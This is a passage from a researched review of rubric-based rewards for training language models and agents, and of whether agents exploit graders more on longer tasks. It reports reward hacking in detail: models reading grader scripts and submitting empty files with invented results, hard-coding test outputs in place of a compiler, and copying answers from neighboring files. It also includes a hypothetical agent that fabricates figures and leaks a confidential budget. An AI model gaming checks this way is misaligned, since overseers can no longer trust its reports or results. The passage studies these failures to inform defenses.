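| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great, varied pairs | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% |

In longer runs in health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Refining the rubric with four varied pairs delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it.

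The refined rubrics still made many mistakes on pairs of stronger answers. The first rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of these pairs, and the refined ones on up to 49.2%. The researchers counted ties as wrong, so figures below 50% don't mean the rubrics were worse than chance. The varied pairs produced slightly lower accuracy than the four great pairs (47.9% against 49.2%) but better policies, so accuracy on stronger answers can't fully explain how good the policies were.

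Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates. Following the 2022 experiment, they chose this setup to isolate how well a rubric captures one model's preferences, so it can't reveal anything that GPT-4.1 overlooks. The method may also do little about the shortage of negative criteria. Two excellent answers usually differ in what they include, so comparing them is a poor way to discover faults. When the researchers sorted the health refinements by type, the most common was requiring an explicit statement or justification (16.7%), while penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%.

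### Looking for the missing criteria

Developers can write negative criteria for faults that they already know about. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues did this in *AdvancedIF* (2025) after policies began writing long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *CARE* (2026) gives such criteria a veto:

reward = rubric score × s₁ × s₂ × …

Each s is 1 if the answer avoids a particular trick and 0 if it uses it. One violation reduces the whole reward to zero, so the policy can't offset it with high scores on other criteria. But a veto also makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. If a rubric has five vetoes and the judge wrongly applies each one to 3% of honest answers, about 14% of honest answers lose their entire reward.

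A veto can stop a known trick from earning reward if the judge recognizes it. It does not remove the fall, because the policy can switch to a fault that nobody has listed, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit at a time. The direct evidence on ordinary negative criteria is also discouraging. Gunjal and colleagues measured no difference when they removed the penalties from their rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs did not test penalties, because every criterion in their training data had a positive weight.

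Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for unlisted faults before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, has language models attack a rubric and repair it:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge grades the answer with the rubric. If it receives full marks, a separate model checks that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality.
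3. A repair model revises the rubric so that this answer no longer gets full marks.
4. A reviewer model checks that the new criteria detect the defect and that the valid old ones are still there.
5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row bring no accepted revision.

For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might only check that the answer names Paris. An attacker could pass it by writing that Paris is the capital of France, a country in Asia. The repaired rubric would also check where the answer places France.

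The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. Most of the gain therefore required both a written answer and a deliberate defect, which fits the idea that faults are easier to find in a bad answer than to list in the abstract. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, growing on one benchmark from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

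The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small Qwen policies on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, a 7-billion-parameter policy won 39.6% of comparisons after RubricArmor training and 40.0% after *Chasing the Tail* training. After a correction for length, the figures were 33.6% and 31.9%. RubricArmor's policy evidently relied less on long answers, which its developers call indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. They compared finished policies and did not follow a reference score through long training runs, so we cannot tell from their results whether the fall disappears or merely comes later. Their attacker is a prompted model, and a policy that trains for thousands of steps may find faults that the attacker missed.

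Another approach is to revise the rubric while the policy is learning. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei and colleagues proposed using comparisons between pairs of responses to find new criteria during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite the paper for the argument that a rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. Faults are much easier to describe once they have appeared, so the method could help with the criteria that rubric writers tend to omit. Developers of research agents have also adopted evolving rubrics.

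*EvoLM* (2026) tests whether it matters when the rubric writer is trained. One version trained a rubric-writing model, froze it and then trained the policy. The other alternated between training the two. The frozen rubric writer was more accurate on RewardBench 2, a fixed test of reward models, but the alternating version produced the better policy. As with judges, accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to usefulness in training. The paper attributes the alternating version's advantage to rubrics that keep distinguishing between the policy's current answers.

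Revising a rubric can make it worse. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the rubric writer earns reward partly for criteria that separate strong answers from weak ones. That reward alone could favor criteria that separate answers by something irrelevant, so the writer also earns reward for staying close to rubrics prepared in advance. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the policy's errors but preserves what the original rubric was meant to require. These safeguards limit drift but may also preserve the original rubric's omissions.

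Revising the rubric may only delay the fall in true quality, as retraining on fresh labels did in Gao and colleagues' calculations, although nobody has shown that their formula applies to rubrics. Nobody knows whether continuous revision could keep up with a policy indefinitely. The model that writes the revisions would have to detect each new fault in time.

### Changing how criteria add up

A rubric that lists everything important can still reward bad answers if meeting minor criteria makes up for missing an essential one. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion worth 5 points and five minor ones worth 1 point each. An answer that meets only the essential criterion gets 5/10, and so does an answer that meets only the five minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats this kind of compensation as a main cause of reward hacking and proposes grouping criteria so that an answer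 earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a gate instead. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In the example above, the answer that misses the essential criterion would drop from 5/10 to 0. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero. Gates remove the incentive to collect easy points after missing an essential criterion, but they also remove the training signal when every answer in a group fails one, which is most likely on hard prompts.

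Criteria can also depend on each other. An answer shouldn't get credit for explaining why a diagnosis is dangerous if it has named the wrong diagnosis. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents these dependencies as a graph and adjusts the judge's scores before adding them up.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort HealthBench's criteria into completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication, and train on one group at a time. Averaged over five runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.716 with this method, compared with 0.690 when trained on the usual weighted sum of all the criteria. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.788, compared with 0.762.

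Lan and colleagues explain the gain partly by variance. Averaging several imperfectly correlated scores gives a total that varies less than each of them, which they argue weakens the learning signal. In their measurements, the variance was 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. But the version of GRPO they describe divides by the standard deviation, so a uniformly smaller spread would cancel out. A more likely benefit is that a policy can't make up for poor accuracy with completeness while it trains on accuracy alone. The training and test prompts both came from HealthBench, so scores could improve while faults that its rubrics miss remain.

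*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a rising total score hides divergence between the rubric's dimensions. It recovers these dimensions and balances them in the reward, and reports less rubric hacking on chat, science and medical tasks.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give continuous scores, and defines a criterion's gain as the average score for answers that meet it minus the average score for answers that don't. If a judge is confident about whether an answer names a city but hesitant about whether it argues well, the gains might be 20 and 5, and naming the city would then count four times as much as arguing well.

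Correcting this by giving all criteria the same gain can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did so using true labels, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Fan and colleagues' method instead limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers. It produced the best rankings among the methods they compared, and the best score on WritingBench when they used it as a reward.

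These aggregation methods reduce particular incentives to game a rubric. Their reported gains are mostly in final scores or rankings, which don't show whether the fall would return with longer training. No formula for combining the criteria can penalize an error that none of the criteria covers.

### Randomly removing criteria

Rubric Dropout, the remedy that Yang and colleagues tested in the science and medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, has the most direct evidence about the fall. At each training step, it removes a random share of a prompt's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It grades all responses to the prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

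With dropout, a shortcut aimed at one criterion will sometimes earn nothing. Suppose that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, one response has an advantage of 1 from a single criterion and another has the same advantage from ten criteria contributing 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both responses keep an average advantage of 0.5, but the standard deviation across random removals is 0.5 for the first and only 0.16 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for narrow improvements than for broad ones.

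It doesn't make that reward smaller on average, however, so a shortcut that pays under the full rubric still tends to pay. This suggests that dropout should slow exploitation more than prevent it, and the results with the 8-billion-parameter policy in science are consistent with that:

| Criteria removed | Best reference score | Average, steps 400–600 | Fall by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 points |
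| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 points |

Dropping half of the criteria reduced the decline by about a quarter but did not noticeably delay its start, since all three runs still peaked near step 200.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether dropout would lose its advantage in longer training. They extended the runs without dropout and with 50% dropout to two passes over the prompts, and the dropout run stayed ahead in both medicine and science. They then compared the two policies at points where the training judge was wrongly accepting the same share of criteria. At such points after the first pass, the dropout policy's reference score in science averaged 1.6 points higher, so dropout seems to do a little more than slow the policy's progress along the same path.

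In medicine, removing 20% to 50% of the criteria gave late scores at or above those without dropout, but removing 60% lowered them by half a point, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every important aspect of an answer. POW3R, an existing method, does nearly the opposite of dropout by giving more weight to criteria on which the policy's responses differ. Its late score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for training without any remedy. Yang and colleagues suspect POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to game.

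Duplicate criteria are another weakness. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure, removing each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It produced higher reference scores than ordinary dropout in both domains and at every model size.

The gains from ordinary dropout were less consistent. In science, 50% dropout raised the late score by 7.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy but by only 2.1 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, which did better with 30% dropout. In medicine, the gains ranged from zero to 3.0 points, smaller than the 3.1-point difference between two runs with the same settings.

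## How are long agent tasks rewarded when no exact check exists?

A judge can read all of a single answer, but an agent may search the web, open files and run programs dozens of times before it finishes, and its grader often sees only the result. Developers can check the state the agent leaves behind, read the record of what it did, or grade its final product with a rubric. One research agent trained on changing rubrics kept improving for 4,000 steps, far longer than the single-answer policies trained against weak judges. Most other designs lack a comparable test because their developers did not track a reference score during training or did not train a policy.

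### What changes over many steps

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that operate software by clicking and typing. A typical task in this field takes 50 to 200 steps and gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes it and 0 otherwise. The policy has to learn from that one number which of its actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

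GRPO in its basic form gives every action in a run the same advantage, so a good result reinforces useful and pointless searches equally. Over many runs, useful actions should still be reinforced more, because they occur more often in successful runs, but this takes time. If 40 steps contribute equally and independently to the variation in reward, each accounts for 2.5% of it, and the rest is noise in the learning signal for that step. A judge that wrongly credits one criterion likewise makes all 40 actions more probable.

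Graders may also be unable to see much of the outcome. Hu and colleagues describe these tasks as partially observable, meaning that the agent sees only signs of the environment's true state, such as a screenshot but not the contents of the database behind it. Graders often have the same limited view. A screenshot with the message "Saved" looks the same whether or not the server stored the file.

### What a final report can hide

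Suppose a city asks an agent whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The agent takes 40 steps, and a judge sees only the final report. The rubric gives 3 points for the purchase cost, 2 for the maintenance cost, 2 for the range in winter and 3 for a reasoned recommendation. Here are six errors the agent could make:

| Step | Error | Can a rubric for the report detect it? |
|---|---|---|
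| 5 | Reads only studies paid for by bus makers | Only if a criterion requires independent sources |
| 12 | Copies a price of $750,000 as $570,000 | Only if a criterion states the right price |
| 20 | Invents a maintenance cost after a page fails to load | Only if a criterion states the right cost |
| 27 | Uploads the city's confidential budget to a public website | No |
| 33 | Makes two calculation errors that cancel out | No |
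| 39 | Leaves out the range in winter | Yes |

A grader using the rubric can easily spot omissions. The grader can catch a false figure only if the rubric's writer already knew the true one, and can't catch an action that left no trace in the report.

Suppose the agent attempts the task eight times, and the maintenance page fails to load every time. In four runs, the agent invents the cost, meets every criterion and gets a reward of 1. In the other four, it admits that it couldn't find the cost and gets 0.8. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so every action in the first four runs gets an advantage of +1 and every action in the other four gets −1. If the agent also uploaded the budget at step 27 in one of the first four runs, training makes that upload more likely too.

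### End states, traces and probes

An end-state check examines what the agent changed rather than the report. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent edits a program's code, and hidden tests then run on the edited version. Tests that failed before the edit must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass, which catches some unwanted side effects. For agents that use graphical interfaces, Hu and colleagues list similar evidence, such as the address of the page the agent reached or a confirmed database transaction. They consider these tasks a natural fit for RLVR but caution that the checks may be incomplete or open to gaming.

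A program that checks the end state of a task needs access to that state. Hu and colleagues argue that agents must work through the screen because so much business software offers no way for other programs to connect to it. A checking program would often be unable to connect either.

A judge can instead read the trace, the record of the agent's actions and observations. Chen and colleagues call criteria for individual actions or reasoning steps process-level rubrics, as opposed to output-level ones. A process-level rubric could catch the upload at step 27. But the judge has to read every step, including the agent's own explanations, which may persuade the judge. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) withheld traces from their graders because earlier research had found that an agent's reasoning can unduly influence the verdict.

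Checking only part of the trace is a compromise. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a research agent partly on a citation reward. A judge compares each claim in the report with the passages that the agent cites for it. It rates their support for the claim, r, as 1, 0.5 or 0 and their relevance, p, as 1 or 0. The claim's score is 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both are 0, and the reward is

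0.6 × (average claim score) + 0.4 × (share of citations that point to a passage the agent retrieved).

This check can detect the invented maintenance cost, but the penalty is small. If the report makes 20 claims and supports the invented cost with a relevant passage that doesn't contain the figure, the average claim score falls from 1 to 0.95 and the citation reward from 1 to 0.97. Inventing the cost adds 0.2 to the bus rubric reward and takes 0.03 from the citation reward, so it still raises the total if the two rewards count equally.

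A grader can also collect its own evidence, as in ProRe, a reward system for agents that use graphical interfaces. For example, after a shopping agent reports placing an order, such a grader could check the order history. This helps when the last screenshot is ambiguous and no program can query the database. The grader still misses anything it doesn't check, and it may make mistakes while operating the software.

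### Rubrics that change during training

Shao and colleagues built DR Tulu to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. They started from Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned it on about 16,000 example traces, and then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics. For most questions, the method works like this:

1. Before training, a search engine finds documents about the question, and GPT-4.1 uses them to write initial criteria. These stay in place for the whole run.
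2. At each training step, the policy researches the question eight times and writes eight reports.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the eight reports, along with the search results behind them, and adds a few criteria. Positive ones reward strengths that the existing rubric misses, and negative ones penalize faults.
4. The judge scores every report on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted total goes into GRPO with some smaller rewards for citations, searching and format.
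5. A program deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five with the most varied scores.

The rubric writer therefore has more information than any single attempt. If one of eight searches finds an important study, a new criterion can require all eight reports to mention it. Searching also makes the criteria more specific. Of the criteria GPT-4.1 wrote without searching, 22% stated a concrete fact that a report should contain, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria. More specific criteria address the weakness in the bus example, where the rubric could catch a false figure only by stating the true one.

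In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a policy on a single request for a survey paper, with one initial criterion. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. The rubric writer detected this and added a penalty for irrelevant code, and the policy wrote less of it than under a fixed rubric. The deletion rule may weaken such penalties, though, because once no response contains code, all eight score the same on that criterion and the program removes it. The policy could then start writing irrelevant code again until the rubric writer detects it.

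The researchers measured the gains themselves on four sets of research and health questions:

| Checkpoint | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| Step 1,000 | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| Final, about step 4,000 | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

The paper gives the first average as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5. Gemini models graded ScholarQA and DeepResearchBench, and GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench. GPT-4.1-mini, which was also the training judge, graded ResearchQA, so the gain on ResearchQA is weaker evidence. Shao and colleagues also tested an early checkpoint on three sets of short questions with known answers. Its average rose from 58.0 to 61.3, although reinforcement learning used only questions that need long answers.

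DR Tulu is the only agent here with a reference curve. Shao and colleagues tracked its average score on ScholarQA, HealthBench and DeepResearchBench for up to 4,000 steps, stopped training when the average began to level off, and report no fall. By the end of training, the policy had gone through its questions 14.5 times, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge policy peaked on HealthBench after about two passes. Most of DR Tulu's HealthBench gain came after step 1,000, so stopping by then would have missed most of it. This is some of the best evidence that long optimization against a soft reward can work.

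Why it worked is less clear. In a 2,500-step comparison, removing the changing criteria lowered the average by at most two points, though the gap was growing. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something else, perhaps the initial search-based criteria or the fine-tuning. A strong judge was not essential. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, served as both judge and rubric writer, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, only 1.3 points lower than with the GPT models.

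Fixed rubrics could also raise the score on one benchmark but not on others. In 500-step runs on scientific questions alone, a rubric written without searching raised the ScholarQA score by 9.8 points but lowered the other three benchmark scores by about two or three points each. A search-based rubric raised ScholarQA by 9.4 points, lowered ResearchQA by 1.7, and barely changed the other two.

The main run also shows that a quality can decline when the reward leaves it out. Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped improving and slowed training. A comparison up to step 1,300 showed no harm. But citations got worse later in the main run, and the team turned the reward back on from step 3,350. They probably noticed the decline through the benchmarks. If so, the benchmark scores helped steer the run and are not fully independent measures of it.

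The training reward would have been a poor guide for choosing between runs. A policy trained without the fine-tuning got a higher training reward than one trained with it, but did far worse on the benchmarks. Within a single run, training reward and benchmark scores usually rose together.

DR Tulu's tasks are also short for an agent, with an average of three or four tool calls per question during training. The benchmarks grade its final reports mostly with rubrics and language-model judges, so a fault that such rubrics tend to miss could grow without lowering any of these scores.

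### Rubrics written after inspecting the code

Software is a useful test of soft rewards because hidden tests can measure whether a rubric picks working code. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI ran such a test on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each program's code for up to 30 turns and wrote a rubric, without access to the hidden tests or the official fix. The rubric covered which files should change and whether the edit does what the problem description asks, avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and should run properly. GPT-5 then graded each proposed edit by reading it, without running any code. A formula from Gunjal and colleagues turned GPT-5's verdicts into a score.

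Two Qwen models each proposed 16 edits per problem, and the highest-scoring edit went to the hidden tests. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| How the edit was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written after inspecting the code | 40.6% | 54.2% |
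| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing with the rubric achieved more than half of the possible improvement over a random choice for both models. Writing the rubrics from the problem description alone, without inspecting the code, lowered the share of problems solved by 4.0 and 1.4 percentage points. Inspection makes it possible to name the file and class that the edit should change in a criterion, which might otherwise refer only to the file responsible for a feature.

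These gains come from selection. Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores, so there is no training curve that could show overoptimization. The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of only about 1.8 for choosing the best of 16, which is very little optimization. The paper leaves training to future work and lists reward hacking and credit assignment among the difficulties.

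The disagreements between rubrics and tests suggest where training might go wrong. A random edit that passes the tests gets a higher rubric score than a random failing one 88.6% of the time. GPT-5 reviewed a sample of criteria that had marked down passing edits and judged 54% of the deductions useful, mostly because the edit missed the root cause or an unusual case that the tests may not cover. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, for example because the criterion required one particular fix. Even the official human-written fixes averaged 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics, and criteria about which files to change were a recurring cause of lost points. A policy trained on these rubrics could get more reward for matching the rubric writer's preferred solution than for finding an equally good one.

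Cost is less of an obstacle for rubrics than for reasoning judges. A rubric cost about 25 cents to write and 0.3 cents to apply to each edit, and a training run could reuse it each time the problem came up.

### Expert rubrics for one of an agent's actions

Developers can also train only one part of an agent. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard. Their agent rewrites a user's question as a search query, retrieves passages and answers from them. They trained only the rewriter, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the reward applies to a single action and credit doesn't have to be divided among many steps.

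Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric of four criteria, including keeping the user's intent and naming the important people or places. A frozen language model scores rewrites against this rubric. The reward is a weighted average of the rubric score and a score computed by a formula that measures how well the retrieved passages contain the answer.

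The aim was a dense reward, one with many possible values. If a rewrite succeeds with probability p, a group of G rewrites with a yes-or-no reward teaches the policy nothing with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

because every rewrite succeeds or every one fails. For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 43%. In the experiments, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups under the yes-or-no reward, compared with about 44% under the full reward. The paper emphasizes groups in which everything fails, but it puts these at 18%. If both figures describe the same groups, every rewrite succeeded in about three-quarters of them, so a dense reward would mostly be ranking rewrites that already work.

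The researchers tested the rewriter on 9,000 general-knowledge questions, not financial ones, and measured how often a passage with the answer was among the top three results:

| Query | Answer in top three |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Rewriter trained on the yes-or-no reward | 68.0% |
| Rewriter trained on the retrieval formula alone | 71.9% |
| Rewriter trained on the formula and expert rubric | 74.0% |

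The abstract reports an improvement of up to 6%, measured in percentage points over the yes-or-no reward. That comparison is not entirely fair, because training resampled uninformative groups for the dense rewards but not for the yes-or-no reward. The gain over leaving the question unchanged is 2.1 points.

The rubric also made training more robust. Policies trained to get the answer into the top ten results were tested on getting it into the top three. The policy trained on the retrieval formula alone scored 69.0%, worse than no rewriting, while those trained with the rubric scored about 73.6%. Training on the exactly computable reward alone had fit the policy too closely to the top-ten cutoff, and adding a soft reward largely corrected this, though each figure comes from a single run.

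Two language models that played no part in training also rated the agent's final answers against the known answers. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.743 with the retrieval formula alone and 0.755 with the rubric. They rated only the finished policies, so their ratings could not show whether answer quality rose and then fell during training.

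## Do agents exploit their rewards more as tasks grow longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to reach a result that its grader accepts but its designers would reject. Most experiments that vary the length or size of a task find more exploitation on longer ones, though the increase is uneven. The choice of model, the files it can open and the difficulty of the honest solution can matter as much as length.

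### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose each of n steps gives an agent an independent chance p of a wrong outcome that the grader will accept. The agent gets through all n steps without one with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.5%, the chance grows like this:

| Steps | Chance of at least one accepted wrong outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
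| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A flaw that looks negligible in a single step therefore affects most runs of 200 steps. Hu and colleagues give 200 steps as the upper end for typical agents that operate software.

Real steps aren't independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the total chance of an exploit. Agents correct some of their own errors, and a long run gives a grader more evidence. If the agent or the grader catches nine out of ten exploits before the end, the effective p is 0.05%, and the chance at 200 steps drops from 63% to 9.5%. Runs also differ. If half of them never cheat and the other half have a 1% chance at each step, the average is still 0.5%, but only 43% of runs contain an exploit after 200 steps, and the share can never exceed 50%.

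Experience can make the total grow faster than the formula predicts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of text games in one continuous session and could cheat. They often discovered how only after several games, with wins and losses, so p rises during a run. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This repetition doesn't change the chance of at least one exploit, but an affected run contains many. These results come from 20 runs for each of three models, and two other models never cheated in this set-up.

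### Chains of up to seven steps

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varies task length directly. It has four families of technical tasks: data pipelines, log analysis, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. Each family has six steps, and later steps need the files that earlier ones produce. Thirteen models worked in an isolated computing environment with a command line and Python but no internet access.

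One task asks the agent to train a small model and report its performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, found that it never opens the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. Fixed rules flag such runs from their logs. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, disagreed with three of the flags and found no missed exploits.

The exploit rate was low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then stayed level or dipped slightly. The formula would instead give a smooth curve. Matched to 8.1% at five steps, it predicts 3.3% at two and 11.2% at seven.

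Thaman attributes the jump at step 5 to hidden tests. Agents can mostly check their own work through step 4, but at step 5 the grader starts testing on data they can't see. An agent that can't tell whether honest work will pass has more reason to take a shortcut. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all four task families. According to the paper's task descriptions, the grader already runs hidden tests at steps 3 and 4 of the tasks that involve speeding up a program.

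The sample is also small. Each model attempted five chains at each length, or 65 across all models, so a rate of 8.1% is about five chains. A few more or fewer would change the shape of the curve.

A second comparison has more data behind it. Every step comes in a standard version and a hard one, with the same shortcuts available in both. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. The last column shows what the formula predicts for the hard version if each tool call carries the same risk in both:

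| Model | Standard | Hard | Hard, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 4.6% | 9.2% | 8.4% |

The average increase in cheating is close to the prediction, but individual models deviate from it. Cheating rates rose much more than the formula predicts for models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks, and slightly less for models that often did. The hard versions also have tighter time and memory limits, more decoys and more hidden checks, so the increase can't be attributed to length alone. Thaman interprets the results as agents turning to exploits when the honest route becomes complicated compared with the shortcut. Cheating rose in all 13 models, although for some, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the increase is too small to be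 significant by itself.

### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures task length by the size of the program the agent has to write. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. The agent can run a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature, while held-out tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test might need all three in one query. The paper measures exploitation as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

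Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of task size. At the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, but the abstract presents nearly the same number as the growth of the gap in general. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size is only a rough guide to the gap, with an R² of 0.21.

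The paper counts the whole gap as reward hacking, though most of it isn't deliberate cheating. In one typical case, an agent wrote a database whose features each worked alone but couldn't share information. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. An honest programmer who tested one feature at a time could make the same mistake, and a larger program has more combinations of features to get wrong. The agent's intentions matter less for training, because this database would earn full marks from a reward based on the visible tests.

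Deliberate exploits were rare, but one was extreme. OpenAI's Codex agent, asked to write a C compiler, instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table because it picks the version with the best visible score.

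Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none closed the gap completely.

### Runs that last for hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between two and ten hours to work on software projects that the researchers estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted each of 20 projects five times, for 1,300 runs. The researchers then used a language model to help them review the full record of every run for exploits.

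In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step toward an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work with a clear way around the checks. None of these 132 submissions earned a reward. Before release, the researchers had a separate agent try to cheat on each task and fixed the loopholes it found. During the runs, software blocked some shortcuts, and hidden tests graded the finished program.

Attempted exploits and accepted exploits are therefore very different quantities. The p in the formula covers only outcomes that the grader accepts, and strong checks can keep it low however long a run lasts. But the audit can find only exploits that leave a trace. An exploit that passed the hidden tests and went undetected in the audit would be counted as a legitimate success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

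On the same projects, GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. A formula that uses only the number of steps can't account for these differences.

All the projects are long, so these rates can't show whether exploitation grows with length. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that, on tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs that appeared successful involved cheating, but this figure has the same limitation.

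In one comparison within *SWE-Marathon*, reward hacking even made up a larger share of failures in the agent program with typically shorter runs. GPT-5.5 ran in two agent programs, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Terminus 2. Its median run used 4.8 million tokens in Codex and 0.4 million in Terminus 2. In a detailed review of failed runs, reward hacking accounted for 24% of its failures in Codex and 57% in Terminus 2.

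The shorter runs may be shorter partly because cheating is quick. One of Thaman's tasks is to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 did it in two by copying the answers from a file in a neighboring folder. The length of a finished run is therefore a poor measure of task length, so experiments on the effect of task length have to vary the task itself.

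*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking fell as datasets grew. Its agents built machine-learning models from data with planted shortcuts, such as near-copies of the same example in the training and test data. Language-model judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. More data doesn't necessarily mean more steps, so this doesn't contradict the other results, but it does show that bigger tasks don't always bring more exploitation.

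### Access and optimization pressure

Agents on long tasks usually need broad access to files and tools, and some of that access leads to answers or to the grader. Thaman measured the effect of closing off four routes:

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Separate verification of each step | 4.4% |
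| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

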